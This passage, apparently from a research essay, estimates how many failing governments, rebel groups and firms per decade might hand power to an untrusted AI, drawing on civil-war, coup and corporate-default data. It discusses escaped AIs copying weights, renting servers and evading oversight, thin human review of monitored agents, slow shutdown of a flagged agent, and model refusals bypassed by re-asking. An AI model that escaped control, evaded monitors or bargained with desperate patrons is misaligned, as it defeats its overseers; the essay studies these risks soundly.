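If the same model is right, a side meets the second condition during only a small part of a long war. A war with a 90% chance of stalemate in each period lasts ten periods on average, and in most of them neither side is about to lose. Fearon and Laitin examined 30 randomly chosen civil wars and found that they commonly ended because one side gained or lost foreign support. A government can therefore spend ten years at war and face ruin only in the last month, after its foreign backer has left.

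### How wars end

In a 2015 paper for IDOS, a German research institute, Joakim Kreutz counted 357 endings of civil wars between 1946 and 2012. One side won in 124 of them, or 35%. Peace agreements ended 42 and ceasefires 45. The largest group, 146, had no clear outcome. In these, talks failed, rebels fought among themselves, or the violence fell below 25 deaths a year. Some wars appear more than once because each time fighting stops for a full year counts as a new ending. Repeat endings are useful to count here because a group that survives one near-defeat and faces another five years later has two occasions to gamble on an untrusted AI.

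Victory has become much rarer since the Cold War. Howard and Stark's *How Civil Wars End* uses Uppsala data to show that one side won about 55% of the civil wars that ended between 1946 and 1989, but only 18% between 1990 and 2001 and 22% between 2002 and 2013. In the two later periods, 38% and then 32% ended in settlements, and the rest, nearly half, faded out. Howard and Stark attribute the change to ideas about how wars should end. In their account, the superpowers wanted their clients to win outright during the Cold War. In the 1990s the United States and its allies pressed for negotiation, even where that brought their opponents into government. After September 2001 they became unwilling to negotiate with groups they called terrorists.

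The last of these shifts matters for the count. Of the wars since 2002 that ended in a settlement or faded out, about 11% involved a group that the US State Department had designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. The share was about 41% among wars that ended in victory or were still going in 2013. A designated group has fewer ways out of a war than other rebels, so its leaders have more reason to expect that they will lose everything if they are defeated.

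The Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, reports an even steeper fall in victories. According to Vision of Humanity's *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world*, decisive victories fell from 49% of endings in the 1970s to under 9% in the 2010s, and peace agreements fell from 23% to 4%. According to the same site's *The rise of endless wars*, nearly 70% of endings in the 2010s came through low activity, compared with about 20% in the 1970s. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Howard and Stark, who counted ceasefires as settlements, dropped cases in which a party ceased to exist, and stopped at 2013. A fair range for recent victories is 9% to 22% of endings.

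But some sides lose without a recorded victory. Kreutz warns that a conflict may drop to "low activity" because the army has nearly beaten the rebels, and that the data don't record why the fighting subsided. Settlements can also hide a defeat. Guatemala's civil war ended with a UN-sponsored peace deal, but Fearon and Laitin note that the army had almost completely crushed the guerrillas, who received only minor concessions. An estimate based only on recorded victories would miss such groups.

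Victories also tend to come early. In Kreutz's data, wars that one side won lasted around six months on average, while those that ended in a peace agreement lasted almost five years. Only nine victories came after five or more years of fighting. But the two most recent rebel conquests of a capital came after nearly 20 years of war in Afghanistan and 13 in Syria, so the long, stalled wars in the present list may endanger more of their participants than this pattern suggests.

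### Governments and rebels that lose

Fearon and Laitin's data help identify the losers of civil wars since 1955. They coded outcomes by whether the rebels got what they were fighting for.

| Outcome | Wars over central government | Wars over a region |
|---|---|---|
| Government wins by force | 31 | 23 |
| Government mostly wins, or stalemate with small concessions | 9 | 6 |
| Power-sharing or substantial autonomy | 9 | 11 |
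| Foreign powers impose an end | 4 | – |
| Rebels win by force | 17 | 8 |
| Total ended | 70 | 48 |

Rebels took over the central government in 17 cases, about a quarter of the wars fought for control of it and roughly three per decade. Governments defeated rebels in 54 cases across both central and regional wars, or about ten per decade. In the eight regional wars that rebels won, the government lost territory but usually kept the capital, so those wars don't add to the number of governments facing ruin. These figures cover only rebellions that grew into civil wars. Armies and police defeat many more groups before that point, but most of those are too small to matter here.

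Rebels who lose are in danger even if the victor is generous. When Biafra, which had broken away from Nigeria, surrendered in 1970, the officer who signed the surrender soon got his old rank back with full retirement benefits. His predecessor had fled into exile, and Biafra no longer existed. Both leaders lost their power, so both fit the definition.

A defeated rebel group normally has less to hand over than a defeated government. It may have a few thousand men, no air force and no legal authority, and it can rarely offer an AI many computers. But Islamic State governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria before it lost its last town there in March 2019, and the Houthis govern much of Yemen. Because most groups have little to offer, counting them all equally overstates the danger, and those with the most to offer should be considered separately when the count is narrowed to actors that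 could enlist an AI.

### Wars between states

Defeat by another state seldom ends a regime, mainly because few states go to war to end one. Fearon and Laitin cite an older estimate by Paul Pillar that two-thirds of wars between states end in negotiated settlements, while two-thirds of civil wars end in victory for one side. After a war between states, both armies can go home, so neither side has to trust the other as much as a rebel who disarms has to trust the government. The median war between states that began and ended after 1945 also lasted less than three months, compared with about seven years for civil wars.

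Most of the eight interstate conflicts of 2025 fit this pattern. India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan fought limited clashes in which neither side tried to conquer the other's capital. The eight also include the conflict between Yemen's Houthis and the United States and Britain, because UCDP defines a government as the party that controls the capital, and the Houthis control Sanaa. No regime fell by force in any of the eight that year. Ukraine's government, however, clearly faced ruin in late February 2022, when Russian columns were advancing on Kyiv. It no longer counted as facing ruin by early April, when they withdrew.

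Few regimes have fallen this way. Since 1970, foreign armies have driven out the governments of South Vietnam (1975), Cambodia and Uganda (both 1979), Grenada (1983), Panama (1989), Kuwait (1990), Afghanistan (2001) and Iraq (2003). In three other countries, military rulers lost power at home soon after a defeat or a failed intervention abroad: Pakistan in 1971, Greece in 1974 and Argentina after the Falklands War of 1982. The total is eleven in about 55 years, or two per decade. The state itself disappeared only in South Vietnam and Kuwait. Other defeated rulers kept power for years, including Gamal Abdel Nasser in Egypt after 1967 and Saddam Hussein in Iraq after 1991.

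### Syria and Sudan

The war that ended in Bashar al-Assad's fall shows that one war can put the same government in the count twice, with its enemy counted in between. The rebels had wanted to remove Assad since 2011, so only the second condition was in doubt. In the spring of 2015 they captured the city of Idlib, and Islamic State took Palmyra. That July Assad said publicly that his army was short of men and had to give up some areas to hold others. A reasonable date for his government to enter the count is therefore between April and July 2015. Russia began bombing his opponents on 30 September, and within a few months he was no longer likely to fall.

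By early 2020 Assad's main remaining opponent in the north-west, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, was in danger instead. Syrian and Russian forces were pushing the Islamist group, which governed Idlib, towards the Turkish border. It would have entered the count in January or February and left after Turkish troops intervened and Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire on 5 March.

The same group led the offensive that began on 27 November 2024. Aleppo fell within three days, but that may not have convinced Assad that he was finished, since he had lost half the city before and survived. Hama fell on 5 December, which opened the road to Homs and Damascus. Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had rescued him in earlier years, but neither sent substantial help this time. He fled on 8 December. The government therefore belongs in the count from some point between 30 November and 5 December, for about a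 week at most. If Assad still expected the Russians to save him, he believed he faced ruin for only a few hours.

The war over the government of Syria accounts for ten conflict-years in the Uppsala totals from 2016 to 2025. It included two episodes of ruin, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's in 2020 and Assad's in 2024. Counting some of the smaller rebel groups that lost eastern Aleppo in 2016 and the suburbs of Damascus in 2018 would add a few more.

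Sudan's war, still under way in 2026, is harder to judge. It began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023 between the army, led by the country's ruler, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force led by his deputy. RSF fighters surrounded Burhan in the army's headquarters on the first day, so the government counts from the start. It was out of immediate danger by late August, when Burhan reached Port Sudan. The earlier total already includes this government, because the VOA list of coups covers the fighting of April 2023.

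A second entry is possible for December 2023, when the army abandoned the city of Wad Madani and the RSF seemed able to advance almost anywhere. It is unknown whether Burhan's officers then thought defeat more likely than not. The army recovered, and in March 2025 it retook the presidential palace in Khartoum. Losing the palace was a serious setback for the RSF but probably didn't put it in the count, because the RSF still held most of Darfur, in the west. In October 2025 it captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold there. According to Bartlett, RSF fighters then killed tens of thousands of civilians, which gives everyone on the army's side reason to expect no mercy if the RSF wins.

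Sudan had between one and three episodes of ruin up to the end of 2025, depending on how strictly one counts. Someone counting groups by name might count the same force twice and add another episode by mistake, because Uppsala University attributes the capture of El Fasher to the Sudan Founding Alliance, the coalition that the RSF leads.

### A count per decade

The estimate needs separate figures for governments losing civil wars, governments losing to other states, and rebels.

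Rebels overthrew two governments between 2016 and 2025, in Afghanistan and Syria, and Fearon and Laitin's longer record shows about three per decade. Assad's government in 2015 and Sudan's in 2023 came close to defeat but recovered. For civil wars, the middle estimate assumes 2.5 defeats and 2.5 narrow escapes per decade, for a total of 5. The low estimate is 2, from two defeats and no escapes, and the high estimate is 12, from four defeats and two escapes for each. For wars between states, the middle estimate is 3, from the historical rate of two defeats per decade plus one narrow escape like Ukraine's.

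The figure for rebels starts from Kreutz's 357 conflict endings in 67 years, or about 53 per decade. If one side wins 15% of them, there are eight victories, and rebels lose about two-thirds of those, or five. In another 55% of endings, about 29, the fighting fades out. If one in five of these was really a rebel defeat, that adds six, for a total of 11. Doubling that to include groups that expected destruction but escaped gives 22 per decade. The one-in-five share and the doubling are guesses, because nobody has systematically recorded these hidden defeats or escapes.

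| Sides facing ruin per decade | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments losing civil wars | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Governments losing to other states | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Rebel groups and breakaway authorities | 3 | 22 | 68 |
| Total | 6 | 30 | 88 |

The low figure for rebels uses the lowest share of victories, 9%, and ignores concealed defeats and escapes. The high figure uses 22% for victories, and assumes that 70% of endings are fade-outs, that two in five of those conceal a defeat, and that two groups escape for every one destroyed. The high figure would mean that almost half of the roughly 150 armed groups active in a decade expected destruction at some point, which is hard to believe when so many are small, long-lived insurgencies. The low total also seems too low, since there were at least seven episodes, counting two in Syria and one each for Afghanistan, Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine,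 Sudan and Islamic State.

The earlier count of governments already includes nearly all the governments in this table, so the war data mainly add rebels, about 22 per decade in the middle case.

These figures are based on past decades, but the years since 2020 have been unusually violent. PRIO says every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year since the Cold War. Conflicts between states doubled in 2024 and again in 2025, and Rustad notes that the trend continued in 2026 with a war between the United States and Iran. Iran's leaders have much more reason to fear for their regime than the governments that fought over borders in 2025.

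Other measures are less dramatic. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026), which uses its own definitions, found armed conflict in 49 states in 2025, one fewer than in 2024, and six conflicts between states, down from eight. More importantly, the number of active conflicts can rise simply because old ones don't end, so the longer lists are partly a result of fewer victories. If ten new wars begin and no old one ends, the annual total rises by ten, even though no side was destroyed that year.

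Unfinished wars still leave more actors at risk of sudden defeat. In Kreutz's data, only 31% of endings without a clear outcome were followed by ten years of peace, and Syria's front lines had barely moved for more than four years before Assad's army collapsed. A past decade is therefore a poor guide to the number of conflicts in 2027–2036, though somewhat better for the number of sides facing ruin. The 65 conflicts of 2025 are about 18% above the ten-year average. Increasing the civil-war figures by that much and doubling the figure for wars between states would raise the middle total from 30 to about 38, which is a small change compared with the gap between the low and high columns.

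## Counting firms close to failure

Far more firms fail than governments or rebel groups. The U.S. Courts recorded 26,941 business bankruptcy filings in the year to 30 June 2026, up from 23,043 a year earlier. At that pace, the United States alone would have about 270,000 filings in a decade, compared with about 30 endangered governments and 22 endangered rebel groups in the whole world. But nearly all of these firms, such as a bankrupt restaurant, own nothing that an AI could use to seriously hurt people elsewhere, so giving one to an AI would not count as enlistment.

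### From filings to large companies

The number of filings also overstates the number of firms, because each legal entity within a large company can file separately. Epiq AACER's *July Small Business Filings Increase 24% Year Over Year* (2026) reports 914 commercial filings in July 2025 under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. A single healthcare system made more than 300 of them. In July 2026 there were 666 filings, including 234 under a simplified procedure for small businesses.

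Defaults by companies with credit ratings are a better starting point, since these companies are usually large. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) counts 145 defaults worldwide in 2024 and 1,251 from 2015 to 2024. S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports a 19% fall in 2025, which implies about 117 defaults. S&P Global's *Credit Markets Research* (2026) counts 91 in 2026 up to early November, compared with 100 by the same point in 2025.

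Even this count includes some companies more than once. Repeat defaulters made up 31% of the total for the first nine months of 2026. Some smaller companies also default more than once. *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2% in 2025, Fitch says* (Tracy, 2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch followed 302 companies that had borrowed from private lenders and recorded 38 defaults among 28 of them.

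A company can default and stay in business. Nearly 60% of the defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept less than the company promised them and the company carries on. S&P Global says these deals are popular partly because investment firms want to keep control of the companies they own. Some of those companies may have been close to ruin before the deal, but others were only renegotiating.

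A low credit rating is an even weaker sign of ruin. On average, about 26% of the companies in S&P's lowest category default within a year, and even in 2009, the worst year since 1981, the share was just under half. Most managers of these companies could therefore reasonably expect to avoid default for the next year. In the decade to 2024, only six companies defaulted in a year that they had begun with an investment-grade rating. The largest technology companies, which own much of the world's computing power, have investment-grade ratings.

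### A softer fall

A chief executive who loses her company normally keeps her savings and looks for another job, whereas a dictator who loses power may lose his life. Her new job may be worse than the old one, but having that option makes a desperate gamble less attractive, as a comfortable exile does for a dictator. A bankruptcy lawyer quoted in WSOC-TV's *U.S. business bankruptcies rose 13% in 2026 amid high borrowing costs* called bankruptcy daunting but "not the end of the world", and said that it offers a fresh start.

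Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, softens the loss further and gives shareholders a reason to gamble. Suppose a company owes 100 and owns assets worth 80. If it closes today, its lenders get 80 and its shareholders get nothing. A reckless project has a 10% chance of raising the assets' value to 200 and a 90% chance of making them worthless. The project lowers the assets' expected value from 80 to 20, but it raises the shareholders' expected payment from 0 to 10, while the lenders' falls from 80 to 10. Shareholders who control the company would therefore choose the project.

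Lenders write limits on borrowing and spending into their loans and watch weak companies closely. If a company files under Chapter 11, its managers usually stay, but they need a judge's approval for anything outside ordinary business, and creditors can object. Handing a data centre to an unmonitored AI agent would be hard to present to a court as ordinary business. A judge can also replace the managers with a trustee. In a British administration, an outside insolvency specialist takes over from the directors immediately. The danger is therefore greatest before the filing, while managers still have control and lenders don't yet know how bad things are.

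A few executives face something closer to a dictator's ruin. S&P's list of the largest rated defaulter in each year includes Enron in 2001, WorldCom in 2002 and Parmalat in 2003. All three had falsified their accounts, and senior executives from each went to prison. Limited liability does not protect anyone from a fraud charge, so a manager in that position has no comfortable way out, and the fraud itself hides what he is doing from lenders and regulators. These three cases show that this can happen at very large companies, but not how common it is.

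### Firms that could give an AI real power

Four kinds of company are worth counting: developers of the most capable AI models, cloud and chip companies, arms makers, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and telephone networks. Nobody keeps a register of companies whose machines or weapons an AI could use to do serious harm, so the numbers below are rough judgements. They leave out, for example, thousands of small water and power companies whose failure or misuse would each affect only one town.

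The default rates are also judgements, informed by S&P's data. Companies rated "B", which have weak finances but are not in immediate trouble, have defaulted at an average of about 3% a year. That rate seems reasonable for AI developers because many of them depend on investors' money. For cloud and chip companies, the assumed rate is 1.5%, which is about the average for all rated companies from 2015 to 2024. Arms makers and infrastructure operators have steadier customers, and governments often rescue them, so their assumed rate is 0.5%, close to the average for "BB", the next rating up from "B".

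| | Firms | Chance of default per year | Defaults per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 15 | 3% | 4.5 |
| Cloud and chip companies | 60 | 1.5% | 9 |
| Arms makers | 100 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Critical infrastructure | 500 | 0.5% | 25 |
| Total | 675 | – | about 44 |

Removing repeat defaults by the same company would leave about 30 of the 44. If managers expected to lose the company in half of those cases, 15 remain. The count should be higher because some companies come close to failing but find a buyer or new investors before they default, and lower because in others the creditors are already making the important decisions. With no data on either correction, the middle estimate stays at 15 firms per decade, on the assumption that the two cancel out.

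Halving both the number of defaults and the share that qualify would give about 4, and doubling both would give about 60. The middle figure is smaller than the one for governments or for rebels, even though firms had by far the largest raw total.

Only four or five of the 15 would be AI developers or cloud and chip companies, but these deserve the most attention. They already have the computers that an AI could use, and an AI might solve their problem by building a better product or replacing expensive staff. An AI would be less useful to other firms. For example, Texas Competitive Electric Holdings, a power company, was the largest rated defaulter in 2011, 2013 and 2014. It had too much debt, and letting an AI run its power stations would not have paid that off.

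The five largest American cloud companies are very unlikely to fail. In *Private Credit, Tech Issuance fuelled by AI, and Increasing Leverage*, S&P Global Ratings projected in February 2026 that they would spend about $600 billion on buildings and equipment that year. The fragile companies are more likely to be smaller ones that borrow to build data centres and rent them out. S&P also found that sales of securities backed by data centres nearly tripled in 2025, to more than $30 billion.

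If the AI boom ended suddenly, many of these companies would fail together. S&P Global Ratings (2025) warned that spending on AI could lead to overinvestment and later trouble for lenders. Bloomberg's *Credit Faces Tough 2027 on Default Risk* (2026) describes a November survey of 100 market participants, more than 90% of whom expected a higher default rate among the weakest borrowers by the end of 2027. They named a slowdown in AI investment as one of the most likely reasons for investors to pull money out of credit markets.

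The end of the technology boom around 2000 shows how quickly defaults can rise. Defaults among rated companies rose from 57 in 1998 to 230 in 2001, and in both 2001 and 2002 more than 9% of companies rated below investment grade defaulted. If half of the 60 cloud and chip companies had a 10% chance of default in each of two bad years, about six would default in those two years, compared with nine over the whole decade in the table.

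### Companies that are not in danger

A failing AI developer with four months of cash might let its newest model run research with little human review, to save on salaries and catch up with its rivals. But successful developers are already moving toward the same practice, so a developer may not need to be facing ruin to enlist an untrusted AI.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this process "handoff", meaning the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to AI agents, including safety assessments and decisions to release a model. The report defines handoff as complete when no human takes part in doing the work, reviewing it, or deciding what to do next.

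According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies have gone furthest in delegating the work itself to AI. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's main codebase. Review is also shifting to AI. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is roughly one in every one to two million of all records. Humans still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating those too.

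They attribute the trend to competition and the advantages of speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 10 of them for human review, and agents learn to do the other 90 days' work ten times as fast. The project now takes 19 days. A rival that also has agents do the review, at the same tenfold speed, finishes in 10. Human review has gone from a tenth of the project's time to more than half, and keeping it delays the project by a larger proportion as the other work gets faster.

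In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own work. Outsiders have little means of checking it. Pistillo and colleagues note that the published version of the most extensive independent assessment of such work so far left out most of the decisive evidence.

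This may already count as enlistment. The companies want help against rivals, which is one of the purposes in the definition. Pistillo and colleagues argue that developers can't guarantee that their agents are aligned, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. That supports calling the agents untrusted. It is less clear whether they have real power. People still approve the results of the work that Claude leads, but an agent can do harm before anyone looks at a result. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

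Today's practice is a borderline case of enlisting an untrusted AI. A company would clearly qualify if it let agents approve the release of their own successors before independent evaluators had found solid grounds to trust them with that decision. Some company may well do this before 2037 while its sales are growing and its investors are happy.

### What desperation adds

The total rate is the chance that a firm facing ruin enlists an untrusted AI for any reason. What desperation adds is the difference between that rate and the rate among secure firms of the same kind over the same length of time. If q₁ is the rate for failing firms and q₀ the rate for secure ones, then

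added by desperation = q₁ − q₀

Suppose five AI developers or cloud companies face ruin in a decade, and each has a 25% chance of enlisting an untrusted AI, compared with 20% for similar companies in good times. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least one enlists an untrusted AI is 76%. Most of that reflects what these companies would do even if they weren't facing ruin, which adds only five percentage points to each one's chance. The chance that ruin makes the difference for at least one of them is about 23%, assuming that it never dissuades a company that would otherwise have gone ahead.

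The per-actor probability for firms should therefore be the difference, q₁ − q₀. A failing company that enlisted an untrusted AI for ordinary competitive reasons would still count as an instance of the event, but it would be weak evidence about whether ruin makes people reckless. The same subtraction makes sense for governments, since a secure army may also hand over too much to an AI, but only AI companies have published figures that give even a rough idea of the rate among secure actors.

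Desperation might add very little. If nearly every AI developer hands its research to agents by 2030, q₀ will be close to 1, and failing developers can hardly do so more often than the rest. They could even do so less often, since a failing company has less money for computers and faces more questions from creditors, and the troubled American banks described earlier cut their risks.

Competition makes the comparison harder because some developers think an early lead in AI could become permanent. A company in third place might have plenty of cash and still expect to fall permanently behind within five years. It should be counted as secure, however frightened its leaders sound, unless they expect to lose the company or their control of it. Counting secure companies like this as desperate would leave some of those under the most competitive pressure out of q₀, and the calculation would then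 attribute the effects of ordinary competition to desperation.

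## Which of these actors could enlist a powerful AI

The middle counts for a decade were 30 governments that expected to fall, 30 sides losing wars and 15 failing firms. The total of 75 is too high for N, the number of exposed actors, because some governments are counted twice. Other actors could not get a powerful AI, would fall before they could use it, or have nothing important to give it.

### Merging the counts

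Only the governments overlap, because a government that is losing a war is more likely than most to appear in a list of coups as well. *The causes and outcomes of coup during civil war* (Bell and Sudduth, 2015) found that about one in four coup attempts takes place during a civil war, and that the risk is much higher when the rebels are strong enough to threaten the government's survival. *Who Punishes the Leader?* (Sudduth) found the risk of a coup to be about 82% higher during a civil war than in peacetime.

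Sierra Leone shows how double counting happens. The Revolutionary United Front invaded in March 1991 and quickly took large parts of the east and south. President Joseph Momoh's soldiers were poorly paid and trained, and they lacked weapons, radios and transport. In April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers deposed him. If Momoh expected to lose the war, his government belongs in both counts, even though it was one ruling group that could have made one decision about an AI. Senior members of the junta carried out another coup in 1996, during the same war, so two endangered governments could produce four entries.

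Wartime coups also fail more often than other coups, according to Bell and Sudduth. A government that survives one may still be losing the war, so the coup and the war count as one episode unless the danger passes in between.

A quarter of the 30 endangered governments is seven or eight. The war count includes five governments that were losing civil wars, and all five could easily be among the 30 already. The three that were losing to other states could be too, because the count of 30 included rulers removed by foreign armies and allowed for others who narrowly survived. Removing all eight lowers the total from 75 to 67, about 11%. The low total falls from 20 to 17 and the high total from 248 to 228.

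Cutting the whole total by a quarter would be a mistake, because rebels and firms don't suffer coups. The share of coups that happen in wartime has probably been higher than a quarter since 2020, when soldiers began to move against governments that were fighting rebels in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Chad. But even if every coup took place during a war, the overlap could not exceed the eight governments in the war count, so the exact share has a limited effect on the total.

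### Access

A capable system here means a general-purpose model that can plan and carry out long tasks by itself well enough to change an actor's chances of survival. Whether one exists affects all the actors, so it can't be used to filter them individually. The count assumes that one exists throughout the decade. If the first one arrived at the start of 2031, about 40% of the actors would have faced ruin too early to enlist it.

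The easiest way to get a powerful model is to download one. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests.

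The lag is somewhat longer for some skills. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills, from October 2026, and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

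These figures may overstate the open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and found that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

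Even a doubled lag would remove few actors over ten years. If the 67 actors face ruin at an even pace, six or seven do so each year. A six-month lag would keep a capable system from about three of the 67, and a one-year lag from about seven.

Access would fall much more if developers stopped publishing their strongest models. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026. A government could also forbid the release of dangerous weights. The White House's voluntary review of new models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). Stricter rules would not recall models that people have already downloaded.

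The actor also needs computers. According to the investor Tunguz, the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, so two standard servers with eight chips each could run the model. Almost any government could afford two such servers, but a small rebel band probably could not.

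Renting is even cheaper. AISI estimates that one long hacking run, in which a model processes 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models' built-in refusals offered little protection. When DeepSeek's model sometimes declined a task, the testers just asked again.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and small pariah states. The United States already attempts part of this through export controls. In October 2023 it extended its licence rules for advanced AI chips to countries under American arms embargoes, which include Myanmar and Sudan, and it has revised its chip rules several times since. Such controls can stop a junta from building a large data centre, but they are much less likely to stop it from smuggling in two servers or renting some abroad through a front company.

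Other routes are less reliable. A closed model's developer can watch how a customer uses it and close the account, so an actor that depended on one could lose access in the middle of a war. Stealing the model's weights would require skilled hackers. A foreign patron could supply a system, as Russia supplied troops to Niger's junta. An AI that had escaped its developer could also offer itself, as in Shulman's scenario.

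About 80% of endangered governments, half of rebel groups and 90% of the firms could probably obtain a capable system. If developers stopped publishing powerful models, the shares might fall to 40% of the governments, 10% of the rebel groups and 70% of the firms. If powerful models soon ran on cheap hardware, the shares might rise to 95%, 80% and 100%. Powerful models running on cheap hardware soon is plausible, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

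### Time

The warning an actor needs depends on what it has already installed. Downloading Kimi K3 over a fast office connection would take about three hours. Finding servers, connecting the model to drones or bank accounts, and persuading officers to follow its orders could take weeks. But an army that already used a general-purpose model for its paperwork could skip most of this and widen the model's permissions in an afternoon. A month's warning is a reasonable middle estimate, with one week and three months as the extremes.

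In war, roughly half of the endangered sides would have had a month. Of the seven clearest cases from 2016 to 2025, four lasted about that long or longer: Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's crisis in early 2020, Ukraine's in 2022, the Sudanese government's in 2023, and Islamic State's long retreat. The other three were much shorter. Afghanistan's government fell nine days after the Taliban captured their first provincial capital of that summer, Assad had a week at most in 2024, and Nagorno-Karabakh surrendered within a day. (Azerbaijan had blockaded Nagorno-Karabakh for nine months beforehand, so its leaders may have expected the end much earlier.)

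Coups usually leave less time. The middle count of governments excludes rulers who never expected to fall, but it includes some who learned of the danger only a day or two before soldiers moved. Of its 30 governments, 15 suffered an open attempt or a forcible removal, and 15 feared one that never came. The second group's fears had more time to develop, so if three of the first 15 had a month's warning, perhaps nine of the second 15 did. That would make 12 of the 30, or 40%. The share might be 70% if a week is enough, and 20% if three months are necessary.

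A reasonable estimate is that 60% of rebel groups would have enough time to enlist an AI, with a range of 40% to 80%, because an army usually needs weeks to clear a group from its last territory. Firms have the most warning because loans have known repayment dates and a company can often calculate when its cash will run out. About 80% of failing firms should have enough time, with a range of 60% to 90%. The rest suddenly lose a crucial customer or lender, or creditors take control before the managers can act.

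### Means

An actor also needs something that would matter to the AI or to the outcome. A server farm could matter to an AI that wants to keep running. An artillery brigade matters to the outcome, even if the AI has no use for it afterwards, because a disobedient AI could use the guns to shell a city.

Nearly every government has an army, a treasury, territory and the power to make laws, but some that face ruin have already lost most of these. For example, a president whose soldiers have all joined a coup commands little more than his bodyguards. Allowing for such cases, about 80% of governments facing ruin could enlist a powerful AI, with a range of 60% to 95%.

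Far fewer rebel groups qualify, because few that lose a war are ever as large as Islamic State was. A share of one in five, with a range of 10% to 40%, may be too high. The count omits armed groups that fight only one another. DW reports 75 such conflicts in 2025, some of them between Mexican drug cartels. A cartel losing to a rival may have more money and drones than a typical insurgency, so omitting these groups probably lowers N slightly.

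All 15 firms have machines or weapons that could do serious harm, but only the AI developers and cloud companies are likely to have a problem that an AI could solve. They make up about a third of the 15, though the share could be a quarter or a half.

### The objection from weakness

Even if all these numbers are right, the actors and the AI might never need each other. Actors facing ruin are mostly weak, and an AI powerful enough to save them might not need their help.

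Suppose r is the level of ability an AI needs to rescue the actor, and i is the level it needs to get what the actor offers without the actor's help. A bargain makes sense to both only if the AI's ability is between r and i, because below r it can't rescue the actor and above i it doesn't need the actor. If i is no higher than r, no level of ability makes a bargain worthwhile for both.

There are good reasons to think i might be low. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a threat on the scale of a state, and cites research suggesting that models could copy their weights, rent cloud servers and evade oversight. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and that an escaped AI could use the same methods. An AI that can pay for its own servers gains little from a junta that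 may soon fall, and if it wants a patron, a rich and stable country is a better choice.

The objection is strongest against an escaped AI that chooses its patrons, and has little force when the actor chooses the AI. A general who connects a downloaded model to his drones doesn't have to offer it anything it wants, and the model may have no plan to leave. He has still enlisted it, because enlistment only requires giving an AI weapons in return for help.

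The objection also assumes that rescue is difficult, but how difficult it is depends on the enemy. Niger's junta needed only its presidential guard and some Russian help against the mutineers of August 2026. An AI that warned such a government a day early, or coordinated a few hundred loyal soldiers, might save it even if the AI were far from able to survive as an independent power.

A government losing a civil war still has the resources of a state, including bases, power stations, prisons and a seat at the United Nations. Assad had all of these a week before he fled. A few endangered governments have also had nuclear weapons. Plotters detained the Soviet president in 1991, Pakistan's army overthrew its prime minister in 1999, and mercenaries marched towards Moscow in 2023. That is about one challenge per decade, and it is unclear whether the Russian president expected to fall in 2023. Uppsala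 University lists four nuclear-armed states, Russia, Israel, India and Pakistan, among the parties to conflicts between states in 2025, but none of their governments was close to falling. Endangered nuclear-armed governments therefore add almost nothing to N, though one of them could do far more damage than all the other actors on the list.

An AI may also need things that intelligence alone does not easily provide. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, discusses a kind of company through which an AI could hold assets. The paper argues that courts could monitor these companies and confiscate their property, whereas an AI without one would gather resources less visibly. This is its response to the worry that such companies would give a deceptive AI resources it could not otherwise easily assemble. A desperate government could remove that safeguard by giving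 an AI a company, a bank licence and a guarded data centre, and telling the courts to leave the company alone.

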